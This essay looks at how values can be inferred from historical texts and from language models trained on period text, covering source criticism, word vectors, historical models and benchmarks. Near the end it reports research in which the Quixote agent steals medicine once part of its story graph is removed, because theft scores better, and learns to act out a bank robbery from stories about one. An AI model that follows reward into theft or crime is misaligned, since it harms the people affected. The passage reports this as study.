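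People who testify in court are answering somebody's questions. Bloch cites the historian Lea's finding about the trial of the Templars, a medieval military order. Templars from two different houses confessed to the same atrocities and blasphemies when one inquisitor questioned them, while Templars from the same house gave different confessions to different inquisitors. The judges had evidently dictated the answers. A machine that took these confessions as evidence of what Templars believed would learn what the inquisitors expected to hear.

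It can also be unclear whose values a will expresses. Historians of sixteenth-century England have read the religious opening lines of ordinary people's wills for signs of a shift from Catholic to Protestant belief. *Becoming a Historian* calls this evidence suggestive but not conclusive. The lines may have been customary, or a clergyman may have supplied them, in which case they are evidence about clergymen.

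### How an expert was deceived

Hermann Rauschning was a Nazi politician who headed the government of Danzig in 1933 and 1934, then broke with the party and left Germany. In 1939 he published a book of conversations he said he had with Hitler. Laqueur (1995) writes that Rauschning seldom saw Hitler and never talked with him alone for more than a few minutes. Laqueur describes the book as anti-Hitler propaganda, which he considers legitimate as such, and apparently also an attempt to make money. Rauschning later bought a farm in America with his earnings.

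Bloch wrote vividly about forgery, but the conversations still deceived him. According to a footnote in the London Review of Books, he cited them three times, without questioning them, in *L'étrange défaite*, his account of the fall of France. In the same book he remarked that, as a historian, he knew better than anyone how difficult such an analysis was.

The Spectator's *Hitler Behind the Scenes* (1939), a review of Hermann Rauschning's book of conversations with Hitler, acknowledged that Rauschning had reconstructed the talks from notes but saw no reason to doubt their "substantial accuracy". The introduction to the Dutch translation, *Inleiding bij de vertaling van Gespräche met Hitler door Hermann Rauschning*, mentions a warier reader who looked through the French edition in a bookshop and left it there because it seemed too much like a penny novel. The introduction responds that the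 events in the book really happened.

Rauschning had strong reasons to invent what Hitler told him, and nobody else could confirm their private talks. He appeared credible because he had held high office under the Nazis, and because the words he attributed to Hitler were so damaging that they looked like admissions against interest. But Rauschning wrote those words and wanted them to damage Hitler. Hitler's own interests are relevant only if he really said them. Laqueur still values the book as the views of a contemporary observer, which makes it evidence about Rauschning.

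A machine that judged the conversations by their standing among scholars would have trusted them. Hannah Arendt and the historian Richard Pipes also cited them, and few people knew how unreliable they were until the 1980s. A lack of published objections does not show that experts are satisfied, either. The historian Hugh Trevor-Roper wrote in private letters decades later that he had never cited a document known as Hitler's political testament because he doubted it. He had kept quiet because he wanted François Genoud, who had supplied it, to bring him any further documents.

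### Counting copies as witnesses

When several authors agree, they may be repeating one another. The French general Marbot boasted of crossing the flooded Danube one night in 1809 to seize Austrian prisoners. Two contemporaries gave similar accounts, but one was a friend who had probably heard the story from Marbot, and the other had copied the friend. Military records contradict all three, showing that the Austrians were not on the bank where Marbot claimed to have seized the prisoners and that the river had not yet flooded.

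Suppose ten texts from the port all describe the townspeople as devoted to the festival, and each has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of that devotion. If the texts are independent, the ratios multiply to 3¹⁰, or 59,049. If eight of them derive from one original, those eight count as one, which leaves three independent sources and a combined ratio of 3³, or 27. A sceptic who began at odds of 1 to 99 would end up 99.8% confident of the devotion in the first case and 21% confident in the second.

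Shared mistakes are the best sign of copying, because independent authors rarely make the same ones. Even so, two scribes each replaced the rare Latin word *raptio* in a play by Terence with the familiar *ratio*, and Bloch saw no need to suppose that either had copied the other. Agreement is most convincing when the accounts differ in other respects. Langlois and Seignobos recommended treating texts as dependent until there is evidence that they are independent. A program that adds up every document it finds instead treats them all as independent.

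Repetition can lead people to believe in an event that never happened. Many historians wrote that crowds in England rioted in 1752 to demand the return of eleven days the government had dropped from the calendar. According to *Becoming a Historian*, research by Robert Poole showed that the riots never happened.

A copy can still be evidence of values. An editor who reprinted an essay in praise of charity chose it over other essays, which is some evidence about the editor and the readers he hoped to please. The reprint adds no evidence that the essay's author was sincere. A scribe who copied whatever the abbot gave him made no such choice, so his copy adds no evidence of either kind.

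### Who is missing

Even genuine, independent and honest records may come from the wrong people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an elite makes up 5% of a population. In the elite 70% hold some value, and among everyone else 30% do. The true share is

0.05 × 0.70 + 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.32

If the elite wrote 90% of the surviving texts, a machine that counts texts will instead find

0.90 × 0.70 + 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.66

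A minority value now looks like a majority one. Adding more texts from the same archive would only increase the machine's confidence in the wrong estimate.

If the author of each text is known, the machine can correct the count by weighting each group by its share of the population. With 1,000 texts, each of the 100 from outside the elite would then count about 170 times as much as an elite text. The estimate returns to 32%, but it depends almost entirely on those 100 texts and has a margin of error of plus or minus eight or nine points. Ten thousand more elite texts would hardly reduce that margin. The correction also assumes that the ordinary people who left writing resembled those who did not, and it cannot account for a group that left no writing.

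Records often survive for reasons unrelated to their contents. French villages seldom had archives of their own before the Revolution, so Bloch told people researching a village to find out who its lord had been in 1789. If the lord was a church or a noble who fled abroad, the state seized the papers, and a public archive probably still has them. If he was a noble who stayed, his family kept the papers and may since have lost them or let rats destroy them.

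Losses of records do more harm when they depend on what the records contain. Courts preserved the papers of bankrupt firms, whereas successful firms eventually pulped their own, so a machine studying merchants' appetite for risk might read mostly about merchants who failed. When Britain gave up many of its colonies in the 1950s, its government burned records or dumped them at sea. *Becoming a Historian* suggests that it may have wanted to save storage costs or avoid later accusations. If it wanted to avoid accusations, the missing files would be the ones that most needed reading.

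Digitisation adds its own distortions. The Burney Collection of seventeenth- and eighteenth-century British newspapers already leans heavily towards London. The scanning software used for the online version transcribed fewer than half of the significant words correctly, and did worse on italics and tables. A program counting mentions of charity would therefore miss many, especially on pages with italics or tables.

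### What machines can check

Computers are already useful for finding copied passages. The simplest programs look for shared words, usually giving rare words more weight. *Retrieving Patristic References and Modelling Topics in Bullinger's Reformation Correspondence* (2026), a study of a Swiss reformer's letters, notes that this works for word-for-word borrowing but less well for paraphrase and allusion. The alternative is to represent each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for passages with similar meanings. Schropp and colleagues found that even a two-word overlap in the letters of St Jerome can be a deliberate quotation if grammar and context support it.

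*From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026) tested models on recognising that a passage is borrowed and on finding its source. On every Latin test set, the best model at one task was not the best at the other. A high recognition score alone is not enough for counting independent witnesses, because that requires identifying which texts share an original.

*Loci Similes* (2026), which offers a set of hand-checked borrowings in Latin literature for testing programs that detect them, mentions a system that already indexes billions of matching pairs in early modern British texts. A pair of matching fragments is not enough to identify a copied work, so *Pair-Level Essay-Scale Republication and Reuse from Fragmented Historical Text Reuse* (2026) pieces together reprinted essays from fragments scattered across eighteenth-century books and newspapers. Newspaper editors cut and recombined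 what they reprinted, and earlier systems had handled books or newspapers but not systematically both together.

Programs can also group texts by style to suggest who wrote them, but Bloch's warning about human experts applies here too. Some scholars attributed several royal charters to one notary because the same phrases recurred, although everyone in the office used them. Only expressions that were rare among the author's colleagues help to identify him.

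A historical language model, trained only on text written before a chosen date, might help to date a record. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained one on 54 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) after extensive filtering by date. They used 2,344 events to test its competence and whether its knowledge stopped at the cutoff. If such a model assigned a very low probability to the wording of a letter supposedly from 1890, and a model trained on later text did not, the letter would deserve a closer look.

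Surprise is an imperfect measure of age, though, because a model may have been trained on a famous text. *How Surprising Is Historical Italian to Language Models?* (2026) therefore treats the much-read novelist Manzoni as a best case and compares his work with seventeenth-century editions that have no readily available transcription. The study also found that models could preserve the meaning of old texts even when they predicted the wording poorly. A fair test of machine dating would use obscure documents with secure dates and include some known forgeries. A person would still have to examine the paper, the ink and any erasures, since a transcription leaves them out.

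## Measuring values in historical texts with language models

Nobody can read everything a society printed, so researchers who want to know what a whole society cared about use programs that process text in bulk. Their methods range from counting words to asking a language model to answer as someone from the period would have.

### Word counts and word vectors

The simplest method counts how often a concept appears near words with a moral meaning. A common word list is the Moral Foundations Dictionary, which follows a psychological theory that explains morality across cultures through five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each concern has a good pole and a bad one, such as care and harm. The count misses approval or disgust that an author expressed in words outside the list.

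Word vectors partly solve this. A program gives every word a list of numbers and adjusts the numbers until words that keep similar company have similar lists. "Slavery" can then lie close to the vice words even if no author ever put it in a sentence with one of them. Xie, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2020), in *Text-based inference of moral sentiment change*, used a separate set of vectors for each decade from 1800 to 1999, built from Google Books and aligned so that positions in different decades are comparable. They averaged the vectors of the dictionary's virtue words, did the same for its vice words, and measured how far a concept lay from each average:

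probability of virtue = exp(−distance to virtue) / (exp(−distance to virtue) + exp(−distance to vice))

This calculation has the same form as the noisy-choice model, with closeness in place of reward. As an invented example, suppose "slavery" is at a distance of 1.0 from virtue and 1.2 from vice in one decade. Its probability of virtue is then 0.55. If the distances later change to 1.3 from virtue and 0.9 from vice, the probability falls to 0.40.

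In the real data, "slavery" began the nineteenth century on the border between virtue and vice and moved towards vice, with a drop around the American Civil War. "Democracy" moved the other way, from an association with subversion to one with fairness. Among the 10,000 most common nouns, "propaganda" had the steepest moral decline. The program classed it under authority until about 1910 and under subversion after that.

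To test the method, Xie and colleagues hid each dictionary word in turn and had the program classify it from the rest. Using text from the 1990s, the program correctly classified 90% of the words as virtue or vice, against 50% by chance. This shows that virtue words cluster together, as the method requires, but it isn't evidence of what anyone believed. A more relevant test compared the program's predictions with a 2013 survey that asked people in 40 countries whether eight topics, such as abortion, were morally acceptable. The predictions visibly correlated with the answers, but eight topics are very few, and English books from the 1990s are an odd match for people in 40 countries. The researchers had no independent record of attitudes in earlier decades to compare with the predictions.

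The words that appear near a given word can also change without anybody changing their values. The word's meaning may change. The program classed "gay" as morally irrelevant until modern times, but for much of that period the word meant "lively", so the result doesn't show how people in 1850 regarded homosexuality. The mix of people writing may also change. If opponents of slavery published more and its defenders published less, the program would place "slavery" closer to vice even if nobody had changed their mind.

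Word vectors also don't distinguish holding a view from discussing it. "Jew" was among the ten words that took on moral associations fastest, and the category nearest to it was degradation. That could reflect books that degraded Jews, books that protested against this, or both. A historian would have to read them to find out. *An unsupervised framework for tracing textual sources of moral change* (2021) makes this easier by identifying the texts behind a shift.

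### Building a historical language model

A word vector summarises which words appear near a given word over a whole decade. A language model can assign a probability to an entire passage, given the text before it, and a historical language model does so using only what it learned from period text. The 1913 model that Luo and colleagues trained has 7.24 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In April 2026, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released a larger model with 13 billion parameters, described in *Introducing talkie* (2026). They trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, taken from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose that cutoff because works published by the end of 1930 are in the public domain in the United States.

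A single model of this kind blends more than a century of opinion. The economic historians behind the History LLMs project instead trained a family of models, Ranke-4B, on 80 billion tokens, with cutoffs at various dates between 1913 and 1946. Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2026) went further in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, training small models on five separate periods. Separate models are better for studying how values change because a researcher can put the same question to each, but each model has less text to learn from.

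All this text comes from scanned pages, and scanning errors make models trained on it perform worse. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions performed 30% as well, for the same amount of computing, as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Transcription systems built on modern AI were more accurate, but they tended to insert modern facts.

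The choice of collection affects whose values a model can reflect. Harvard's library supplied almost 98% of the tokens for Luo and colleagues' model. The proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, supplied 0.07%, although they are one of the few surviving records of poor Londoners' speech. This selection comes on top of the uneven survival of records.

Later text also leaks into the training data, since a library may have the wrong date for a book, or an old book may carry a modern introduction. Levine and colleagues built a filter to remove documents containing anachronisms, yet their model, talkie, could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and give some details about the United Nations. Such leaks can distort the values a model learns as well as the facts. If a 1950s editor deplores the way a Victorian novel treats servants, a model trained on the whole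 volume as Victorian text will learn the editor's view as a Victorian one.

Dating is harder still when books have no publication date. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, wanted to train a model on Chinese text composed before 1840, and at first dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. The program mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting collection had very little text from after 1644, except for stray material from as late as the twentieth century. Liu repaired the collection, then checked it again using signs of later text that the repair had not relied on. He found at least four whole books written after the cutoff, and a medical classic containing 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

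Researchers can also test the finished model by measuring the probability it assigns to descriptions of dated events. Luo and colleagues found that historical models assigned lower probabilities to events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's probabilities stayed fairly flat across the centuries. This test confirms that a cutoff is roughly where it should be, but it can miss small leaks. None of Liu's tests on the model revealed the late material that the search of the books had found.

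### Questioning the model

A newly trained language model only continues text. To make it answer questions, developers train it further on examples of requests and replies, and modern examples would bring in modern attitudes. Levine and colleagues made their examples for talkie from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used ratings from a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to improve talkie's answers, and they acknowledge that this influenced its behaviour. After this process, an earlier version answered in lists, like a web article. Luo and colleagues restricted their examples more tightly, allowing each reply to use only words from a particular passage written before 1913, plus a few function words such as "the" and "this".

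Etiquette manuals are a risky source for studying values. They describe how people ought to behave and, like the port town's savings poster, suggest that some people needed to be told. The historian Benjamin Breen tried talkie before its release. In *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026), he found that the underlying model reflected the 1920s well enough, but that its conversational manner was closer to late Victorian. If asked how daughters should treat their fathers, the chat version may therefore give the manuals' answer.

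Breen also asked 100 copies of talkie what year it was, and the median answer was about 1860. When he asked 70 copies about themselves, the answers overwhelmingly described men, and a surprising number described Londoners, with occupations such as physician, journalist and "gentleman". A researcher who asks talkie what people thought in 1930 may therefore get the views of a professional man from about 1860.

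Instead of conversing with a model, researchers can compare the probabilities it assigns to different continuations of a text. Suppose a researcher gives the underlying model the words "For a father to open his daughter's letters is" and it assigns 0.03 to "his duty" and 0.01 to "an outrage". If the model is well calibrated, writers of the kind it learned from were three times as likely to continue with the first. The researcher could change the date or type of publication in the prompt to see whether the ratio changes. But inferring values requires a different ratio, the likelihood ratio, which depends on how often people who disapproved of opening letters would still have called it a duty in print.

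### Asking modern models to speak for the past

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so some researchers adapt a modern one. *ProgressGym* (2024) trained versions of Meta's Llama 3 further on text from nine centuries, producing 18 historical models. It built them to test whether methods for aligning AI could follow changing human values, predict how they would change next, and account for AI's own influence on them. A drawback is that every model, even the thirteenth-century one, started from Llama 3, which had already learned from the modern web.

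It is easier still to tell an ordinary chatbot to answer as someone from a given time and place. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025), an essay by Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens, reported that instructions alone did not produce convincing period style. Further training on old prose helped, but readers could still tell the output from real historical writing. Newer models are much better at imitating style. When the same three scholars and four others tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026, a program that dates prose usually placed the model's imitations within four years of the intended date.

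That test was part of Chronologic, a set of 866 questions drawn from 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) chose most of the texts at random from a library collection and excluded famous authors, whose work models might have memorised. They then added authors to fill gaps in the sample, including more women, a formerly enslaved man, and writers published in Bombay, Dublin and Tokyo. For some questions, the model must supply a missing sentence or clause. Others test knowledge or reasoning as a period textbook would have taught it. For the hardest, the model must write a passage that could have appeared in a particular setting.

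One such question asks how the Indian nationalist Baman Das Basu would have described, in 1922, the British politician Thomas Macaulay's importance to Western education in India. In the authentic answer, Basu credits Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote on the subject. A wrong answer, taken from a British government report of 1882, describes Macaulay's influence as decisive. Both answers are real prose from the period, so a model has to match Basu's outlook as well as the style of the time.

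Underwood and colleagues scored the models in two ways. The first measures whether a model assigns a higher probability to the authentic answer than to false ones, which is practical only for models whose inner workings researchers can access. The second lets a model write its own answer. For the hardest questions, a language model acting as judge compares that answer with authentic and false ones in pairs, and a formula like the one used for chess ratings turns the results into a score. Authentic answers score 90 on average, so the realistic maximum is 90 rather than 100. Six human readers who checked a sample of pairs agreed with this scoring 69% of the time. They agreed with one another only 67% of the time, partly because the sample favoured hard cases.

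The models rank differently under the two methods. When scored on probabilities, talkie came first, favouring the authentic answer on 39.5% of the fill-in questions, against 10.8% for Qwen 2.5 72B, a much larger modern model. When the models wrote their own answers to those questions, talkie scored at most 6.3, a version of the same Qwen model scored 19.1, and GPT-6 Astra scored 93. GPT-5.6 scored highest on writing a passage for a given setting, with 71.7, while talkie scored 32.9. The commercial models have no probability scores, so their performance on the first method is unknown.

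For inferring values, a model's probabilities are more useful than a single answer it generates. The probabilities of a well-calibrated model could show how common an answer was among Quakers of the 1860s. One plausible answer from a chatbot, even after long reasoning, does not show this. Underwood and colleagues suggest taking a piece of advice from a 1910 conduct book and measuring how the probability a model assigns to it changes with the date, country and genre given in the prompt. They conclude that no model they tested is yet good enough for this.

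The researchers tested whether models use the stated setting by giving GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong settings. Its scores fell by about 6 points on fill-in questions, 7 on knowledge and 14 on writing a passage, so the model was responding to the setting and not only to the wording of the question. But it still scored 54.3 on writing a passage, so much of what earns marks seems to be common to many settings.

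The typical fault of the best models is to exaggerate whatever makes old prose differ from present-day norms. Characters say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women become too pious. This is a serious problem if the passages are used as evidence about values, because a model trained on them would overestimate Victorian piety.

Even a perfect score would show only that a model's answers fit what people of the period wrote. A model that always had newly elected medieval churchmen declare themselves unworthy would score well without distinguishing the humble from the ambitious. Underwood and colleagues add that published writing disproportionately reflects elite experience. They say researchers would need a different set of questions to test a model meant to represent people picked at random from the streets of 1850, and that these questions would be very difficult to construct.

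### Whether a model of texts is a model of minds

Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, proposed using language models trained on historical texts as stand-ins for participants in psychology experiments. They hoped such models would reproduce the "collective mentality" of the people who wrote the training texts. If this worked, psychologists could use standard questionnaires to study societies whose members have all died.

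Poibeau (2026) argues in *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* that historical language models represent the surviving archive, not the people who lived at the time. He distinguishes claims about texts, discourse and populations, each of which needs more support than the one before. For example, a claim about texts might be that "duel" occurs near "honour" more often in books of the 1830s than in those of the 1880s. A claim about discourse would be that writers in the 1830s treated refusing a duel as shameful, and a claim about the population would be that men of the 1830s cared more about honour than men of the 1880s did. A historical model could support the first claim directly and perhaps the second. The third also requires evidence about how writers differed from everyone else and whether they meant what they wrote.

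People who build and use the models largely share these doubts. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth (2025) say their models condense archives shaped by historical accident, and warn that the models may reproduce colonial hierarchies. *TimeCapsule* (2026) describes the weights of a model trained on nineteenth-century text as representing the period's textual patterns. Breen thinks asking a model about Abraham Lincoln's private experience of depression would produce historical fiction. He sees more promise in using models to explore what he calls a period's "mental furniture", the assumptions and authorities its writers took for granted.

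Historians have no direct access to past minds either, but they draw conclusions about them from texts, each of which they can subject to source criticism. Researchers can't do this with a model's answer, because it blends sermons, advertisements and court reports. Breen therefore treats the models as new ways to approach the sources, not as replacements for them. If talkie's output suggests that people thought it shameful to refuse a duel, a researcher can treat this as a hypothesis and test it against letters and diaries.

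The way researchers validate such measures can hide the problem. Devereaux (2026) argues in *Success Without Measure* that the same operations that turn texts into scores also determine what counts as evidence that the scores are right. Xie and colleagues' first test, for example, used words from the moral dictionary to check a method built on that dictionary. Such tests could all succeed without establishing any link between the scores and what people felt.

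Historical language models can change people's beliefs about the past even if the models are inaccurate. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people predict how either talkie or GPT-5.5 would judge moral situations. Those who interacted with talkie became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral than people now. The researchers state that the interaction does not establish what anyone in 1930 believed.

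### Checks against surveys

In an interview with Scientific American, Varnum suggested comparing historical models with other records of the same societies, and admitted that this would be a real challenge. For recent decades, the obvious record is opinion surveys, which have their own faults but sample a population and not just the people who wrote its texts.

In *In Silico Sociology*, Kozlowski, Kwon and Evans (2024) had a model trained on text published up to 2019 answer questions about the COVID-19 pandemic as American liberals and conservatives would. Its answers reproduced observed differences between the two groups. The model could not have copied the results of pandemic surveys, because its training text ended before the pandemic. This is encouraging evidence that text can carry information about a population's attitudes, at least for two groups that wrote a great deal about their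 politics.

Tracking how values change is harder. In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) tested six modern models on 10,360 pairs of survey results. Each pair contains one country's answers to the same question in two years between 1985 and 2022. In Bangladesh, for instance, the share of people who called army rule "very bad" fell from 70.1% in 1996 to 38.9% in 2018. The models had to predict the percentage of people who chose each answer in each year. The researchers measured error by how many people would have to change their answer, and how far along the scale, for the prediction to match the survey.

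The models often predicted one year well but missed how opinion changed between years. Where opinion had shifted by at least a moderate amount, the predictions for the two years were both closer to the same year's survey in 80% to 87% of pairs. Each prediction was closest to its own year's survey in only 9% to 15% of pairs. Naming the year in the question improved some predictions and worsened about as many. For large shifts, the models usually got the direction right on family life, but only about half the time on democracy and social inequality.

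Stronger models have a similar weakness. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared four of them, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with surveys from 40 countries on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from concern with security to concern with self-expression. The models generally placed countries near their latest surveyed positions, but several years behind. They understated how far countries had moved, added movement where there had been little, and rarely reproduced a change of direction.

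These results seem to conflict with Chronologic, where models exaggerated the difference between past and present. The two findings could both arise if a modern model relies on a single stereotype for each broad period. It would then give almost the same answers for Canada in 1999 and 2022, and far too pious ones for the Victorians. If so, a model asked to compare 1850 with 1880 would probably understate the change between those years and overstate how far both differ from today.

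Neither survey study tested a model trained only on historical text, and talkie's cutoff falls before regular opinion polling began in the United States in 1935. The latest Ranke-4B model has a 1946 cutoff, so it overlaps with about a decade of polls. A researcher could ask it the pollsters' original questions and compare its answers with the poll results, after removing from its training text any newspapers that had printed those results.

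## Inferring values from fiction

Murder is far more common in novels than in life. A machine that took novels as reports of behaviour would conclude that people often kill one another, and if it also assumed that people tend to choose what they like, it would conclude that they enjoy killing. The noisy-choice model applies to the choices of the author, who could have written the story differently, and of the people who printed, bought and retold it. It does not apply to the murders, because no real person chose to commit them.

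Suppose a printer in the port town sells a short novel about revenge. A ship's captain has a sailor flogged to death. The sailor's brother waits seven years, then finds the captain alone on the quay and drowns him. The neighbours drink to the brother's health. The narrator, an old ferryman who saw the killing, goes home and weeps for the captain and his small daughter.

### Characters, author, genre and audience

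The brother's seven years of waiting suggest that he cares more about avenging his family than about his own safety. Readers can infer this in much the same way as they would for a real person. But the brother is fictional, so his values are evidence about real people only if the author based him on someone real or expected readers to find him believable.

To learn about the author, a reader has to ask what the author would have written with different values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the avenger succeeds in 95% of revenge tales by authors who approve of revenge and 90% of those by authors who disapprove. His success is then only weak evidence of approval, favouring it by about 1.06 to 1. Suppose a narrator mourns the victim in 10% of the approving authors' tales and 40% of the disapproving authors'. The ferryman's tears then favour disapproval by 4 to 1, so a reader who began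 at even odds would be about 80% confident that the author disapproved. But if a censor licensed revenge tales only when a character regretted the killing, nearly every tale would include tears, and they would be evidence about the censor rather than the author.

The killing in a revenge tale is weak evidence about any one author's values because people who buy such tales expect revenge. A machine needs other tales of the same genre to tell which parts are conventional. If the narrators of fifty others celebrate the killing and this one's does not, the author broke with custom, probably on purpose. The custom is evidence about what buyers would pay for.

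People tend to choose stories that suit their character. Dubourg (2026) surveyed 9,201 people in 23 countries and found that personality traits predicted which features they liked in a story. *Reproductive Strategies and Romantic Love in Early Modern Europe* (Martins and Baumard, 2023) cites research which found that people who were more interested in fictional romances were also more likely to be in a romantic relationship, or to want one. But enjoying a story about something is different from wanting it to happen. The people who bought the revenge tale may have longed for justice against captains, or they may just have liked being frightened.

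### What a story leaves unsaid

An author can invent any event but can't dictate how readers feel about it, so he has to appeal to things they already care about. To make readers pity a brutal captain, this author gave him a small daughter. If those readers had thought that children deserve to suffer for their fathers' crimes, the ferryman's tears would have puzzled them. Invented events can therefore be good evidence of real judgements, provided the author knew his readers, as reprints and imitations suggest he did.

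Authors leave many of these judgements unstated. In *Truth in Fiction*, the philosopher David Lewis (1978) asked how something can be true in a story if the author never wrote it. Readers are sure that Sherlock Holmes has no third nostril, for example, although Conan Doyle never wrote this. Lewis's answer was to imagine the possible worlds in which somebody tells the story as known fact, and keep those that differ least from the real world. Whatever holds in them is true in the story.

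Lewis also gave a second version, which compares the imagined worlds with the world as the author's community openly believed it to be. A belief is open in this sense if nearly everyone holds it, nearly everyone thinks that nearly everyone else holds it, and so on. The two versions can give different results. In one story, Holmes concludes that a snake killed somebody by climbing down a bell rope, but a snake expert pointed out that this species cannot climb ropes. Holmes is therefore wrong under the first version of Lewis's rule but right under the second, because Conan Doyle's readers did not know this about the snake.

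On Lewis's second version, we work out what is true in a story from shared beliefs. A historian can do the reverse and infer the shared beliefs from the story. Nobody in the revenge tale suggests taking the captain to court, and no character finds this odd. Readers must have supplied a reason they took for granted, perhaps that courts never convicted captains or that a brother's death was the family's business. Court records might help the historian decide between these explanations.

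Lewis noticed that readers also fill gaps from other stories. If a story includes a dragon and never mentions fire, readers still assume the dragon breathes fire, although none of them believes in dragons. The court could likewise be missing because revenge tales customarily leave courts out, in which case its absence is no evidence about justice in the port.

Another difficulty is that a narrator may not share his community's beliefs. In *The Nature of Fiction*, Gregory Currie (1990) proposed asking instead what an informed reader could reasonably infer that the storyteller believes. This works for the ferryman, who disagrees with his neighbours, but it reveals only one invented person's outlook, not the town's. Lewis's rule covers only what people believed openly. If half the town privately thought revenge wicked but assumed everybody else admired it, an author could not have relied on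 their private view.

### What readers refuse to accept

Readers would accept a sea serpent in the harbour, but they would be much less willing to accept a sentence stating that the brother was right to drown the daughter as well because she had her father's eyes. Most would take it as the ferryman's or the author's opinion, not as a fact in the story. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance.

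Tamar Szabó Gendler (2000), in *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance*, argued that readers are mainly unwilling, not unable, to imagine that cruelty is good. As evidence that people can imagine even impossible things, she wrote a story in which twelve stops being the sum of two primes. She attributed this unwillingness to readers' suspicion that the author wants them to adopt the moral claim outside the story too, which they don't suspect when a story includes sea serpents.

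Resistance could help a historian find where values have changed. If people in the port could calmly read that the brother was right to drown a child, and people today cannot, the two groups probably judge such killings differently. The historian would need evidence of how the first readers reacted, such as letters, reviews or a later edition without the sentence.

The philosopher Stephen Yablo gave an example that does not fit Gendler's explanation. In his story, children on a treasure hunt need something oval, and they find it in a five-fingered maple leaf. Readers refuse to accept that the leaf is oval, although nobody fears being talked into a false view of leaves. Once an author has described the leaf, readers seem to decide for themselves what shape it is. They may judge cruelty in the same way. The difference between the two explanations matters less to a historian than to a philosopher,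 because in both, readers apply their own standards.

Genre is a bigger problem. Liao, Strohminger and Sripada (2014), in *Empirically Investigating Imaginative Resistance*, found that genre affects how strongly people resist a morally deviant claim. Readers who accept a child's death in a myth may therefore be following the conventions of the genre, and would be horrified by the same death in a story set on their own street.

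### Four restrictions on literary evidence

Langlois and Seignobos were more cautious than Lewis or Gendler would require. They allowed historians to use poems and novels, but with four restrictions. The most important for values is that an author's idea of a good or beautiful character shows only his own standards until the historian has compared him with other writers of the time. A single revenge tale therefore shows at most what its author thought of revenge, and may not show even that if he wrote whatever would sell.

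The other three restrictions concern facts. First, an author must have taken the elements of a description from experience, but may have invented the combination. A poet who describes golden doors has come across gold and doors, but perhaps never a golden door. Second, a thing that existed may have been rare, since novelists like to write about exceptional people. Third, the author may have borrowed the thing from another country or century. The flogging in the revenge tale is thus some evidence that captains somewhere flogged sailors, but not that they did so often or in the port.

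Langlois and Seignobos suggested that readers could see why these restrictions matter by asking how far they would trust the same inference about their own society from a modern novel. The first restriction allows for an author who depended on his readers' sympathy, as this one did. But he may have misjudged his readers, and the way to find out is to read other authors, as Langlois and Seignobos recommended.

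### Quixote

In 2016 Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, computer scientists at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed in *Using stories to teach human values to artificial agents* that a machine could learn values by reading. Writers put into stories much that their culture takes for granted and that programmers would struggle to list. Riedl and Harrison's system, Quixote, works as follows:

1. People write short stories about how a particular task usually goes.
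2. A program groups sentences with similar meanings into events, discards sentences that fit no group, and learns which events can follow which. The result is a plot graph, a map of the ways the task can unfold.
3. The program turns this into a tree, in which each path from the root to the end of a branch is one acceptable version of the story.
4. It matches the events to actions that an agent can take in a simulated world.
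5. The agent learns by trial and error. It earns a reward for each action that takes it further along a branch.

In *Learning from Stories*, Harrison, Banerjee and Riedl tested the later steps in a simulated town. The agent had to bring medicine home, preferably a strong drug that required a prescription. It could see a doctor, withdraw money and buy the drug, or it could steal. The researchers wrote 213 stories for this test themselves instead of collecting them from the public, and these produced a tree with 827 nodes. The agent earned up to 10 points for each new event in the tree, depending on how many of the stories included it, and lost 1 point for every other step.

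After 200,000 practice runs, the agent got a prescription, withdrew money, paid for the strong drug and went home. If both the clinic and the doctor failed to give it a prescription, it bought a weaker drug. The researchers then showed 83 people pairs of recordings and asked which agent behaved more like a human. In 108 comparisons with an agent rewarded only for bringing medicine home, people chose Quixote's agent 74 times and the other agent 20 times, and called the rest equal. In 91 comparisons with an agent that copied three human players, they chose Quixote's agent 14 times and the other agent 42 times. People apparently found it odd that Quixote's agent went to the bank between two attempts to get a prescription.

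These people judged whether the agent seemed human, not whether it behaved well. A further test showed that it had learned no rule against theft. Harrison and colleagues removed single events from the tree, as would happen if the program failed to match an event to an action. The agent stole when the missing event was withdrawing money or buying either drug. Buying took an extra step compared with stealing, which lost the agent a point, and it no longer received a reward that made up for the loss.

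Quixote can also learn to commit a crime. In *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) trained it on 60 stories in which paid members of the public described how they thought a bank robbery would go. In one, a robber called John shows the teller a gun and demands the money. Without the stories, a program rewarded when John left with the money had him open the cash register and walk out. With the stories, it learned to act out the kind of robbery people had described. The contributors presumably disapproved of robbing banks, but nobody had asked them whether they did.

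Georgia Tech announced in 2016 that Quixote learns to act like the protagonist of a story. This works if the protagonist is a customer waiting in a queue, but a system that learned this way from the robbery stories would imitate John, the robber, and one that learned from the revenge tale would imitate the man who drowns the captain.

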